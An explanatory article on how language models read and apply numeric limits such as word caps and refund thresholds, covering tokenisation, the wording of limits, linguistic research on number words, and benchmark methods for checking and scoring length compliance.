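# How language models interpret and apply numeric limits in their instructions

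## What a numeric limit asks of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People guide it with written instructions, many of which contain numbers, such as "at most 100 words", "no more than five items" or "refund up to $200". A numeric limit is an instruction that uses a number to restrict a quantity, either in the model's output or in a decision it makes. Researchers usually call such limits "output constraints". *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes the general situation as a task, such as writing a summary, plus one or more constraints that a short program can check.

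A few lines of code can check whether a text stays within 100 words. Because of how language models handle text, keeping to that limit is harder for them than for a person using a word processor, who sees a running count and can go back and delete words.

### Tokens, and writing in one direction

Language models receive and produce text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* roughly estimates that 100 tokens of English equal about 75 words, so a 100-word answer takes about 133 tokens. The ratio varies by language and model; Anthropic's *Glossary* estimates about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 4. A word limit therefore uses a unit that the model does not handle directly. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch as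 one reason models struggle with instructions like "100 words".

The model writes its tokens in order. At each step it calculates which tokens are likely to come next, based on the instructions, the question and its own text so far, and the software picks one and appends it. The model cannot change a token once it is written, so if the last sentence runs long, it cannot go back and trim the second. Writing in order still allows planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, while writing rhymed verse, stored candidate rhyme words well before it reached them. When researchers removed that stored information, the rhyme failed.

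A model's output ends when the model produces a special end token or when the text reaches a maximum length imposed by the software (*How Much is Left?*, 2026). Developers set this maximum outside the instructions, for example with OpenAI's max_output_tokens setting, and the text is cut off wherever it reaches the limit. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) asked models for short critiques of images, for example 30 to 60 words long, and also imposed a software maximum of 200 tokens. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B overran the requested range so far that 92.1% of its critiques broke off in mid-sentence, while the models that kept closer to the range never reached the maximum. A software maximum therefore caps the number of tokens but doesn't make the model write an answer that fits. There is no such setting for a minimum length, and OpenAI advises developers to write one into the prompt.

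### Where the instruction sits, and whether the model reasons first

A limit can come from the user or from a system prompt, a set of instructions that an application's operator places before the conversation and that users normally do not see. UVA RC's *Terminology*, a glossary from the University of Virginia, describes the system prompt as setting the model's behaviour for the entire conversation. Limits placed there need care because the same 100-word cap will apply to a question about opening hours and a question about a tax dispute. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, distinguishes system messages, which come from OpenAI, from developer messages, which come from whoever built the application. Both outrank what the user types. Under that ordering, a developer's cap of 100 words prevails over a user's request for 500.

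Many models can also reason before they answer, producing working that the user sees in summary or not at all. This lets a model draft an answer, number the words and cut the draft before the user sees it, whereas the user receives the first draft when a model answers directly. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) notes that models of the usual design struggle with multistep counting when they have no scratch pad, and reasoning can serve as one. Developers can often choose whether a model reasons. Some of OpenAI's models, for example, accept a reasoning setting of "none". Reasoning also uses output tokens, so a token limit set in software that seems ample for the answer alone may be reached before the answer is complete.

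### The five parts of a limit

Five choices determine what the instruction "Answer in at most 100 words" requires: the number, the unit, the comparison, the scope and the strictness. The wording specifies the first three, only suggests the scope, and doesn't indicate how strict the limit is.

| Part | In "Answer in at most 100 words" | Other possible settings |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 50; 1,000 |
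| Unit of count | words | characters, tokens, sentences, items, dollars |
| Comparison | at most (a cap) | at least (a floor); exactly (an exact target) |
| Scope | the answer | one paragraph; each paragraph; the reasoning as well |
| Strictness | unstated | 101 words fails; or a margin, such as 10 percent |

*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) uses a similar breakdown to generate training instructions. It splits each constraint into a scope, a target (the thing to measure) and a range. The range combines the number and the comparison into an interval from *l* to *u*, and an output with measured value *a* complies when *l* ≤ *a* ≤ *u*. For the 100-word cap, *l* is 0 and *u* is 100. A floor of 100 words has *l* = 100 and no upper end, and a requirement of exactly 100 words sets both ends to 100. "Between 80 and 120 words" combines a floor and a cap. If the scope is "each paragraph", each paragraph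 is checked separately, so one paragraph that is too long breaks the limit.

The unit is harder to define than it seems when someone has to program it. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) counts whitespace-delimited words, meaning any run of characters between spaces, so "well-known" is one word, and so is a dash with a space on either side. Omitting the unit can cause a larger error. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, the instructions for building length checks assume characters when a limit has no unit. "Keep it under 100" would then allow roughly 19 English words.

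The scope of a limit on "the answer" can be unclear, since it might include headings, code blocks or the reasoning that precedes the reply. The study of wording just mentioned counts all visible output, whereas *ReasonIF* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions, including word limits, in their reasoning. The limits in *ConInstruct* (2025) can apply to the whole response, a paragraph specified by number, or each paragraph.

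Under the marking rules in *UNSPECIFIC* (2026), an answer meets "less than N words" only if its word count is below N, and "about N words" if its count is within 10 percent of N. An answer of 100 words would fail "less than 100 words" but pass "at most 100 words". An answer of 108 words would pass "about 100 words" but fail the other two.

Writers of instructions get these parts wrong. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists prompt edits that did poorly at holding GPT-5 to a constrained length. Some set a limit too high to constrain much, such as 200 words. Others set a minimum where the task called for a maximum, or switched from words to characters or sentences. A few limited the length of the user's query but not the answer.

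### Length, items and decisions

Numeric limits serve three uses, and the work they demand of a model differs.

A limit on output length applies to text the model is still writing. Every word counts toward the limit, including any opening pleasantry, which leaves less room for the content.

A limit on the number of items, as in OpenAI's example "List exactly five options", usually involves a small count, which the model can track by numbering the items as it writes. Once it has written "4." at the start of a line, it can use that number when generating the next item. A developer can also have generation stop at the string "6.", which ends a numbered list after its fifth entry. An item limit does little to control length, though, because five items can take up five words or five pages.

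Other numeric limits are thresholds that govern a decision or action. Suppose a shop's customer-service assistant has the instruction "refund up to $200", and a customer asks for $230. The model already has both numbers and must compare them and act on the result. Scope matters more here, because the $200 could apply per order, per customer or per day. If it applies per customer, the model must also keep a running total of earlier refunds. Small overruns can matter more too, since few readers would mind getting 103 words when they asked for 100, but a $206 refund may breach the company's policy.

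### Four ways to miss a limit

To follow a limit as its writer intended, a model has to read the limit correctly, keep count, plan the content to fit, and stop or decide at the right point. Any of these steps can fail even if the other three succeed. Suppose a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn, and the system prompt contains "Answer in at most 100 words".

The model may misread the limit by treating it as a target. If 40 words would answer the question, the model may pad its answer to 98. It has counted accurately, filled the space evenly and stopped in time, but the writer wanted a short answer. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Grok 4, which averaged 181 words with no limit and 280 words under a cap of 1,000.

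Keeping count means tracking how far the current position is from the goal. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) identifies a mechanism in one model that does this, though the mechanism's estimates can be off. In the example, the model plans a suitable answer and ends it when its internal count is 97, but the true count is 118.

A planning failure can occur even when the model counts correctly. Suppose it begins by explaining the chemistry of chlorophyll, the green pigment, and does it well. By word 85, it still hasn't covered the yellow and red pigments or the role of shorter days. It can't go back and shorten the opening, so it must either exceed the limit or leave out most of the explanation. If it stops at word 100, it meets the limit but answers only a third of the question.

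Finally, the model may fail to stop. For example, it may complete an explanation at word 92 and count the words correctly, then add a friendly closing paragraph offering further help, which brings the total to 109 and exceeds the limit. Zhang and colleagues use "cognition-action gap" for a mismatch between a model's grasp of length and the length it produces. A model can also break a limit when the limit competes with the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not repeat any word. Many models prioritize the recipe over the constraint, while models trained specifically on constraints tend to do the reverse.

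A program that only counts words would pass the padded answer and the one-third answer. It would fail the answers of 118 and 109 words without showing that one came from a bad tally and the other from an unnecessary farewell. These two errors need different fixes, so diagnosing them takes more than a word count.

A model can fail to apply the refund threshold in the same ways. If it misreads "up to $200" as the standard amount, it pays $200 to a customer who is owed $60. If it loses count, it overlooks the $150 it refunded to the same customer last week. If it plans poorly, it promises a full refund in its first sentence and calculates the amount in its third. It can also correctly establish that $230 exceeds the threshold and still approve the payment, perhaps because the customer was upset.

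### Rules and standards

Every limit so far has replaced a judgement with a number, whereas "be brief" or "refund a reasonable amount" would still require judgement. Lawyers call the first kind of instruction a rule and the second a standard. A rule fixes its conditions in advance, so applying it takes little judgement, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard names an aim or quality and leaves someone to judge each case, as with "drive at a reasonable speed".

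The driving example appears in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on copyright law. The distinction between rules and standards is much older. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) framed it as a matter of timing, with lawmakers giving a rule its content before people act and a standard getting its content afterwards.

"Answer in at most 100 words" is a rule in this sense, and "be brief" is a standard. A model told to be brief doesn't have to interpret a number or count words, but it must judge how long an answer the question needs. "About 100 words" falls between the two because it gives a number but leaves the margin to judgement. It becomes a rule if someone writes a checker that allows 10 percent either way.

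## Wording the limit

A limit of 100 words can be phrased as "100 words", "exactly 100 words", "at most 100 words", "under 100 words" or "about 100 words". Linguists have long studied how people understand such phrases, mostly in statements that report a quantity rather than instructions that request one. Their findings therefore apply only partly to instructions, but they show where each phrase is ambiguous.

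| Phrase | Word counts that satisfy it on a strict reading | What the phrase leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "100 words" | 100 | whether 97 or 104 would do |
| "exactly 100 words" | 100 | nothing about the number |
| "at most 100 words" | up to 100 | how short the answer may be |
| "under 100 words" | up to 99 | how short the answer may be |
| "about 100 words" | no fixed set | how wide the margin is |
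| "8 to 12 words" | 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 | which length in the range is best |

### Bare numbers and "exactly"

The most disputed wording is a bare number, such as "100 words". Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, holds that "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is strictly false if she came fifteen seconds later, but that listeners accept it because the difference rarely matters. Lasersohn calls the values close enough to pass in a given situation a "halo", which words like "exactly" shrink. "100 words" and "exactly 100 words" would then have the same literal meaning but tolerate different amounts of deviation. Higher stakes also shrink the halo. A writer whose web form rejects the 101st word knows they can't go over, but a model that receives only "100 words" has no information about the form.

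People seem to interpret round numbers more loosely than others. Krifka's *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* gives the example of a Swiss road sign announcing a stop sign in 103 metres. Visitors find the figure absurdly precise, but wouldn't remark on 100 metres. Krifka's explanation starts from a preference for short or familiar number words. Suppose a speaker reports a whole number between 1 and 100, and the listener considers all of them equally likely. A speaker who meant "roughly 38" could have used the shorter word "forty", so "thirty-eight" presumably means 38. "Forty" can be precise or approximate. The precise reading covers one value and has a probability of 0.01, while the approximate reading also covers neighbouring values, and Krifka puts its probability at 0.08. The listener therefore does better to assume an approximation unless the context rules it out, as when someone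 offers a car for one thousand euros and doesn't mean roughly that amount.

Recent experiments suggest that people rarely use this reasoning, by which "97 words" is a precise demand and "100 words" a rough one. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, showed English speakers sentences such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl" and asked whether, according to the speaker, there were 27–33 marbles. Participants agreed 10% of the time when the number stood alone, 6% when the sentence said "exactly 30" and 86% when it said "about 30". Results were similar for numbers such as 32. A training phase may have lowered the 10% figure. When the researchers dropped the training and offered "close to 30" as the paraphrase, agreement for the number alone rose to 37%, still far below the 87% for "about".

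In another of Katzir and Ariel's experiments, participants were more willing to call a slightly wrong number a reasonable description when the number was round. It seems that people know speakers round off but don't assume it when they interpret a sentence. Katzir and Ariel used counted objects and gave no context, and they note that measurements such as distances may be read more loosely. Words are counted objects, so their result, which favours the precise reading, applies to "100 words" more directly than the road sign does.

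### Caps, floors and margins

Geurts and Nouwen (2007), in *At Least et al*, argue that "at most two beers" and "fewer than three beers" differ in meaning, although both allow the same numbers of beers and semanticists had usually treated them as synonyms. "Fewer than three" only places the count below three, whereas "at most two" conveys that two is possible and more than two is not. When they asked Dutch speakers what follows from "Beryl had three sherries", 92% accepted that Beryl had fewer than five, but 78% of responses rejected the conclusion that Beryl had at most four, even though three is within that limit. The likely reason is that "at most four" suggests Beryl may have had four. Nouwen (2010), in *Two kinds of modified numerals*, generalised the distinction to two classes of expressions, those that compare a count with a number and those that set a bound.

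If models have learned this connotation from human text, they may interpret "at most 100 words" as suggesting that the answer could well reach 100. That would help explain why a model sometimes pads its answer towards a cap. This is a guess, because the experiments tested people.

The verb used with a limit also matters. "You may have at most two beers" forbids a third. "You may have fewer than three beers" usually does the same, but it can also mean that having fewer than three is permitted and having four might be too. Geurts and Nouwen admit that this second reading is far-fetched outside a drinking game. On their analysis, "at most" pairs naturally with "may", and "at least" with "must". "You must have at most two beers" is odder because it sounds as if the speaker is unsure what the rule is. "At most" can also suggest uncertainty in plain statements. In an example from *A “de-Fregean”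 semantics*, a flight attendant alarms the passengers by announcing that the aeroplane has "at most six emergency exits", since the attendant evidently doesn't know the number. A writer of instructions can avoid these problems with a plain imperative, such as "Answer in at most 100 words", or with the natural pairing, as in "You may refund at most $200".

"Under five items" permits only four, so a writer who wanted to allow five has cut the maximum by a fifth. The same wording hardly matters in "under 100 words", which lowers the maximum by only one word.

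The margin implied by "about" can scale with the number. In Krifka's model of approximation, a level of one-tenth means that "ten" covers 9 to 11 and "one hundred" covers 90 to 110, much like the 10 percent margin in *UNSPECIFIC*'s marking rules. But "about" doesn't specify one-tenth, so a writer who has a margin in mind can state it as "90 to 110 words". Leaving out the number loses more precision, since *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) reports that a model collapsed the distinctions between several vague intensity words when it turned them into numeric actions.

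### How literally models read numbers

Language models appear to take numbers more literally than people do. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) gave three models short scenes in which a buyer reports the price of a kettle, a watch or a laptop, and asked how probable various true prices were. People slightly favoured exact readings for sharp prices such as $51, but GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a large effect in the opposite direction, favouring exact readings for round prices. Their estimates of typical prices correlated with people's at about 0.9, but the models made poor use of this knowledge when interpreting the buyer. Giving them a worked example of reasoning about the speaker's aims brought their interpretations closer to people's, most of all for Gemini, whose correlation with the human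 answers rose from 0.37 to 0.60.

Newer models show the same tendency. *CogGym* (2026) repeated the task with a buyer who says of a new laptop, "It cost $51." People gave $51 a probability of only about 19% and spread the rest over other prices, many of them far higher. Gemini gave it 100% in every run, and GPT-5.2 averaged about 80%. Claude Opus gave it at least 90% in half of its runs and rated every price equally in the other half.

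Adding "exactly" to a word limit clearly helped at least one model keep to it, although a literal reader ought to treat "100 words" and "exactly 100 words" as the same instruction. For *BELLMAN*, Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) built a system that shortens a model's answers when its servers are busy, and they needed a prompt that would produce a predictable length. They had Gemma-3 27B, an open model from Google, summarise 100 technical papers at targets between 100 and 1,000 words. Of the three prompts they tried, "summarize in exactly N words" kept the summaries closest to the target. They also found that models from several families followed limits in words much better than limits in tokens, although the models work in tokens internally.

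Three prompts tested on one model are weak evidence for a general rule. Reddy and colleagues also measured how close the summaries came to N, which is a looser test than whether they hit N. Still, "exactly" seems to make a model interpret a number less loosely, much as Lasersohn describes it doing for people, and it adds only one word to the prompt.

### One requirement in many wordings

The phrases so far have differed at least slightly in meaning. The October 2026 study *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* kept the meaning the same and changed only the wording. Its test suite, WISE, has 100 short factual or explanatory requests, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models from seven providers answered every request three times under each wording, and the same checker counted all the words in their visible output.

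The researchers left two Gemini models out of their main results. These models averaged only about three words whatever the target, and the researchers couldn't rule out a fault in how their software extracted the text. The table gives the averages for the other eleven models, from two rounds of tests. The last two wordings in the middle group and the last two in the table come from the second round. "Answer using exactly N words" scored 49.2% in that round, almost the same as in the first.

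| How the number appears | Wording | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| "exactly N words" | "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "exactly N words" | "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "exactly N words" | "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "N words" | "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8% |
| "N words" | "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
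| "N words" | "Your answer should have no length other than N words" | 36.9% |
| "N words" | "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" | 34.0% |
| N alone, at the end | "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |
| N alone, at the end | "Avoid an answer with a word count different from N" | 25.2% |
| N alone, at the end | "Use no word count except N" | 18.7% |

Negation explains only part of the difference in scores. The double negative at the top of the table did as well as the plain instruction, and the differences among the top three are small enough to be chance. How the number is phrased fits the scores better. Every wording that contains the phrase "exactly N words" did better than every wording that lacks it, and the three that put the number at the end, away from the word "words", did worst. This pattern became apparent only after the scores were in, and the ten sentences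 differ in other ways, so it is only a lead to follow up.

A further test, which compared affirmative sentences on nine models, supports this. "Answer using exactly N words" reached 54.9%, and the longer "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" reached 48.2%. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" reached only 36.7%, 2.9 points above the "Avoid using any number of words" wording in the same panel, so an affirmative sentence can evidently do nearly as badly as a negative one.

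The study attributes the drop partly to placing the number late. But the number also comes late in the 48.2% sentence, where it is the tenth of eleven words. A more visible difference is that the worst affirmative sentence separates the number from its unit. The study didn't vary position and separation independently, so its results don't show which matters. Either way, putting "exactly 8 words" near the start of a short sentence avoids both problems.

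The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 80.7% to 35.7% when the number moved to the end, yet it scored 83.0% with the "avoid" wording that lowered most other models' scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% to 4.7% with that wording in the first round. Moving the number hardly changed the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning off, so its scores don't show how it performs with reasoning on.

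Asked for the largest planet in five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Jupiter is the largest planet" under the plain wording but added a sixth word, "here", under the "avoid" wording. DeepSeek Chat, told to use no word count except five, answered "Jupiter". Across the eleven models, 9.3% of outputs were only one or two words long under that last wording, compared with 0.5% under the plain one. Such short targets are a strict test, because one extra word is a 20 percent error when the target is five, and an ordinary sentence like "The capital of France is Paris" already fails. These data don't show whether wording would have a smaller or larger effect on a 300-word summary.

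#### Ranges, keywords and formats

Widening the target helped far more than any change of phrasing. Six of the models were also given a range of 8 to 12 words, inclusive, and complied 89.4% of the time when the instruction stated the range positively. The same six averaged about 47% on exact targets under the plain wording, though those targets also included answers of five words. Compliance with the range was 85.8% under a direct prohibition on leaving it, a difference that could be due to chance, and 80.6% under an "avoid" wording. Wording still mattered, but it lowered these models' compliance by 9 points on the range, compared with about 25 on exact targets.

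Wording mattered more for a requirement to use a given keyword exactly once. Compliance fell from 77.4% with the positive wording to 55.3% with a direct negative and 44.3% with "avoid". In most of the additional failures, the answer left out the keyword. The models may have read "avoid" as applying to the keyword itself, rather than to using it any other number of times. GPT-4o mini's compliance dropped from 70.3% to 9.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's improved slightly.

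The "avoid" wording did best, however, when the researchers asked for output in JSON, a structured data format, with nothing around it. It scored 20.6%, against 13.1% for the positive wording. Most of that gain came from GPT-4o mini, which stopped wrapping its answers in extra formatting marks. These findings therefore don't justify a ban on particular words.

#### Rankings and human readers

Wording can also change which model ranks first. Under "Answer using exactly N words", Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first of the eleven. Under "Use no word count except N", it fell to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Among pairs of models with a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% swapped places. A model's rank on a benchmark with a single template therefore depends partly on how well that template suits it.

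To check whether the weaker wordings were simply unclear, the researchers asked five annotators whether each instruction required exactly N words. All five said yes at every target for both "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", but the models' compliance with these two differed by 12.2 points. The other wordings in the check also received at least 90% agreement.

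Five annotators is a small sample, but their unanimous verdict on two plain sentences is hard to attribute to that. A different weakness is that the annotators judged what the instructions meant but did not write answers themselves, so nobody knows whether people would have followed both wordings equally well. The check still shows that a writer can't find a weak wording by asking colleagues whether it is clear.

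### Choosing the words

The most important choice is how much precision to demand. If 95 or 105 words would be fine, asking for exactly 100 gains nothing and creates failures that don't matter. A range such as "90 to 110 words" states the acceptable margin, so both the model and the checker can use it. But it also requires the model to write at least 90 words even when 40 would answer the question, so a cap is better if short answers are welcome.

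For a cap, "at most 100 words" is better than "under 100 words" because the number in the instruction is the largest one allowed, which makes an off-by-one error in the checker less likely. The model may still treat the number as a target. Stating the real aim, as in "Answer in at most 100 words; shorter is fine", addresses that risk. WISE tested exact counts and ranges but no caps, so its advice about phrasing applies to caps only by analogy. A direct prohibition had a small effect on the 8 to 12 range, which suggests that "Do not exceed 100 words" would do little harm. There is less reason to use "Avoid answers longer than 100 words".

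An exact target makes sense when something else depends on the count, such as a display with room for five words. The instruction should then be a short affirmative sentence with "exactly" next to the number and its unit. Most people and most models would probably read a bare "5 words" as exact, but the writer has no reason to rely on that.

Two or three wordings are worth testing on the model that will receive them, and again whenever that model changes. Someone who wrote "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly 8" for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have seen no problem, but moving the prompt to Claude Opus 4.8 would have lowered compliance, even though that model scored higher with the plain wording.

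## Measuring whether an output stays within its limit

To compare two wordings of a limit, or two models, a tester must decide whether each output stays within the limit. People count words differently and can disagree about the same text, so the tester first needs to choose a counting convention.

### What counts as a word

The simplest method, which the WISE tests used, is to split all the visible text at every space and line break and count the pieces. *LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark of length limits in English and Chinese, instead uses a search pattern that counts each run of English letters, digits and apostrophes as a word, then adds the number of Chinese characters. The paper lists hyphenated words as part of the count, but the pattern it prints has no hyphen, so "well-known" counts as two words.

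| Text | Split at spaces | *LIFEBench* pattern, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| well-known | 1 | 2 |
| don't | 1 | 1 |
| $1,200 | 1 | 2 |
| a dash with a space on each side | 1 | 0 |
| "## Causes", a heading in the Markdown formatting code | 2 | 1 |
| 北京大学 (Peking University) | 1 | 4 |

In a 300-word answer written in ordinary paragraphs, these differences hardly matter. They matter more in lists, since splitting at spaces counts every bullet mark as a word, adding ten words to a ten-item list. With a five-word target, an output can pass or fail depending on whether a hyphenated compound counts as one word or two.

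Code is also hard to count consistently. Splitting text at spaces makes "x=1" one piece and "x = 1" three, although both do the same thing. Someone who wants to limit only the explanation can remove code blocks before counting, but then the instruction should also tell the model that code doesn't count.

*LIFEBench* measures Chinese in characters because Chinese has no spaces between words. Thai doesn't have them either, so splitting at spaces gives a few very long pieces, and the search pattern finds nothing. A test in Thai needs either software that divides the text into words or a limit in characters. With limits in tokens, the same answer can have a different length for each model family, because each divides text into tokens in its own way.

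The best way to count usually depends on the purpose of the limit. If a web form will reject long entries, the tester should count exactly as the form does. If only people will read the output, most counting conventions will do, as long as the tester uses the same one throughout.

### Writing the checker

Once the convention is fixed, the checker can be two lines of Python:

```
def keeps_limit(text, low, high):
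    return low <= len(text.split()) <= high
```

For "at most 100 words", *low* is 1 and *high* is 100. Setting *low* to 1 instead of 0 makes an empty answer fail. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" would still pass, so a cap also needs some check on content. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, describes one such check, which gives an answer zero if it is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many of the explicit instructions it follows.

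The checker itself needs testing, ideally with texts of 99, 100 and 101 words and one that contains a heading and a list. The 100-word text catches the common mistake of treating "under 100" as "at most 100". Storing every output with its count, not just a pass or fail, lets the tester rescore old outputs if the convention changes.

### How many outputs to collect

The software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt might produce 97 words in one run and 104 in the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. WISE ran most models at a low temperature of 0.2, while *LIFEBench* used 0.8 for models that don't reason first. Some testers remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, which makes results easy to reproduce but shows only one of the answers users might receive. A test is most informative when it uses the same setting as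 the application.

A small sample can easily make a model look more reliable than it is. A model that breaks its limit 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of producing 20 outputs without a failure. A model that fails 3% of the time has about the same chance of producing 100 clean outputs. These figures assume that the outputs are independent, but repeated answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so testing 100 different questions is more informative than collecting 100 answers to the same one. Even large tests leave a lot of uncertainty about models in general. Each average in WISE covers 3,300 outputs from eleven models, yet the 95% interval for the drop under "Avoid using any number of words other than N" runs from 12.9 to 29.0 points. The interval is that wide because it allows for a different selection of providers, models and questions.

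Testing nearby limits can also reveal failures that a single limit would miss. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 48 prompts with word limits and set the number to every multiple of 10 from 50 to 800. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fail many prompts. The new limit was no harder, since any answer that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second, but the change in the prompt led the model to write a different answer.

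### Pass rate, size and direction

A compliance rate shows how often a model misses its limit but not by how much. With "Answer using exactly N words", the average error over all outputs in WISE was 0.71 words. About half of those outputs hit the target, so the rest were off by about 1.4 words on average. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", more outputs missed, and they were off by about 4.2 words on average.

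It matters whether outputs are too long or too short, because the remedies differ. In the second round of tests, 31.5% of outputs under the plain wording were too short and 19.3% were too long. With "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words", 52.1% were too short and 13.9% were too long. If most outputs are too long, the prompt's writer might lower the number or forbid closing pleasantries, but there may be nothing to fix if most are short and the writer only wanted a maximum.

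For a cap, only overruns count as errors, so the useful figures are how often the model exceeds the limit, by how much on average, and the length of the longest output. The longest output matters most to someone designing a text box. A typical length is worth reporting too, since a model can meet a cap by giving very short answers. The two Gemini models that averaged about three words in WISE did badly on exact targets, but they would have looked excellent if the same numbers had been caps.

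A mean length below the cap is weak evidence of compliance. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* divides each model's mean length by the cap, and the ratio was below 1 for all eight models at every cap from 50 to 1,000 words. The highest ratio was 0.98, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the 50-word cap, where its 140 answers averaged 49 words. If half of those answers had 45 words and half had 53, the mean would still be 49, but half would exceed the cap. The study also treats a ratio of 1 as perfect, which suits an exact target better than a cap. By that standard, Grok 4's mean of 280 words at the 1,000-word cap is the worst result, although a 280-word answer is well within the cap.

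### The first standard test

Automatic checking of this kind became standard with IFEval. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as an alternative to human raters, who are slow and expensive, and to language-model judges, which can be biased. The benchmark has 541 prompts that use 25 kinds of instruction a program can check. One kind asks for at least, around or at most a given number of words. Others set the number of sentences, paragraphs or bullet points, forbid commas, or require a particular closing phrase.

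Zhou and colleagues noticed that a simple checker can reject responses that follow the instruction. If an email must end with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks prevent a match. They therefore report a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program checks eight versions of each response: the original, plus every combination of removing the formatting asterisks, the first line and the last line. The response passes if any version does.

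This works well for closing phrases but not for word caps. Suppose an answer has 92 words followed by a 17-word farewell on its own line. It breaks a 100-word cap but passes the loose check, because deleting the farewell leaves 92 words. Zhou and colleagues warn of such false passes and treat the loose score as a supplement. The strict score is the better guide for length limits, unless the application will delete greetings and farewells before showing the answer.

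A model's score depends on whether the benchmark counts individual instructions or whole prompts. On strict scoring, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of individual instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts. A prompt with a word cap and two formatting rules counts as a failure if the model breaks any of the three.

Scores rose quickly after that. GPT-4o reached 83.7% on strict scoring and 88.4% on loose by late 2024, according to the *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024), and Dong and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-5. They first corrected some flawed or ambiguous prompts, so their figure isn't strictly comparable with the older ones. Still, a test on which the best models score 96% can no longer distinguish well between them.

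A high score here is fairly weak evidence that a model follows length limits. Word limits are only one of 25 kinds of instruction, none of them requires an exact number of words, and some of the limits are very loose. One sample prompt is to say who built the first artificial ice rink in less than 487 words, and the sample answer has 11 words. Dong and colleagues also raise the possibility that models have overfitted to the published prompts. This concern led others to build tests with unfamiliar constraints, such as Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench.

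To test reliability, Dong and colleagues wrote nine variants of each prompt. Three rephrased it, three added a harmless extra requirement, and three changed the constraint or the task. A model got credit only if it passed all ten versions, and GPT-5's score dropped to 78.4%. Some drop is expected, because a model that passed each version 95.9% of the time, with independent failures, would pass all ten only about 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, which suggests that its failures are concentrated in certain prompts. The 78.4% figure is still the more worrying one for someone whose application sends thousands of similar requests.

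### Scoring a miss by its size

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tests length alone. Its 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, consist of 120 open questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarise. Each task appears with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese), and with three kinds of limit, "equal to", "at most" and "at least". The researchers gave the resulting 10,800 prompts to 26 models.

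Their basic measure is length deviation:

LD = (output − target) / target

An answer of 180 words for a target of 200 has a deviation of −10%, which is the difference in length divided by the target. The division makes different targets comparable, since 100 extra words is a large error when the target is 16 and a trivial one when it is 8,192. Averaging deviations can mislead because positive and negative values cancel. With a target of 64 words, an empty answer (−100%) and one of 128 words (+100%) average to zero. Taking absolute values prevents this, but outliers can still distort the average, because an answer can't be more than 100% too short but can be any amount too long. An answer of 2,000 words for a 16-word target has a deviation of 12,400%.

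The researchers therefore convert each deviation into a length score between 0 and 100. For an exact target, the score is

- 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the answer is too short
- 100 × e^(−2 × LD) if it is too long

An answer that meets its cap or floor scores 100. The second formula applies to answers that exceed a cap, and the first applies to answers that fall short of a floor. The table shows the scores for a limit of 200 words.

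| Words written | LD | Exact score | Cap score | Floor score | Checker for "at most 200" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −80% | 2 | 100 | 2 | pass |
| 180 | −10% | 61 | 100 | 61 | pass |
| 200 | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | pass |
| 202 | +1% | 98 | 98 | 100 | fail |
| 220 | +10% | 82 | 82 | 100 | fail |
| 250 | +25% | 61 | 61 | 100 | fail |

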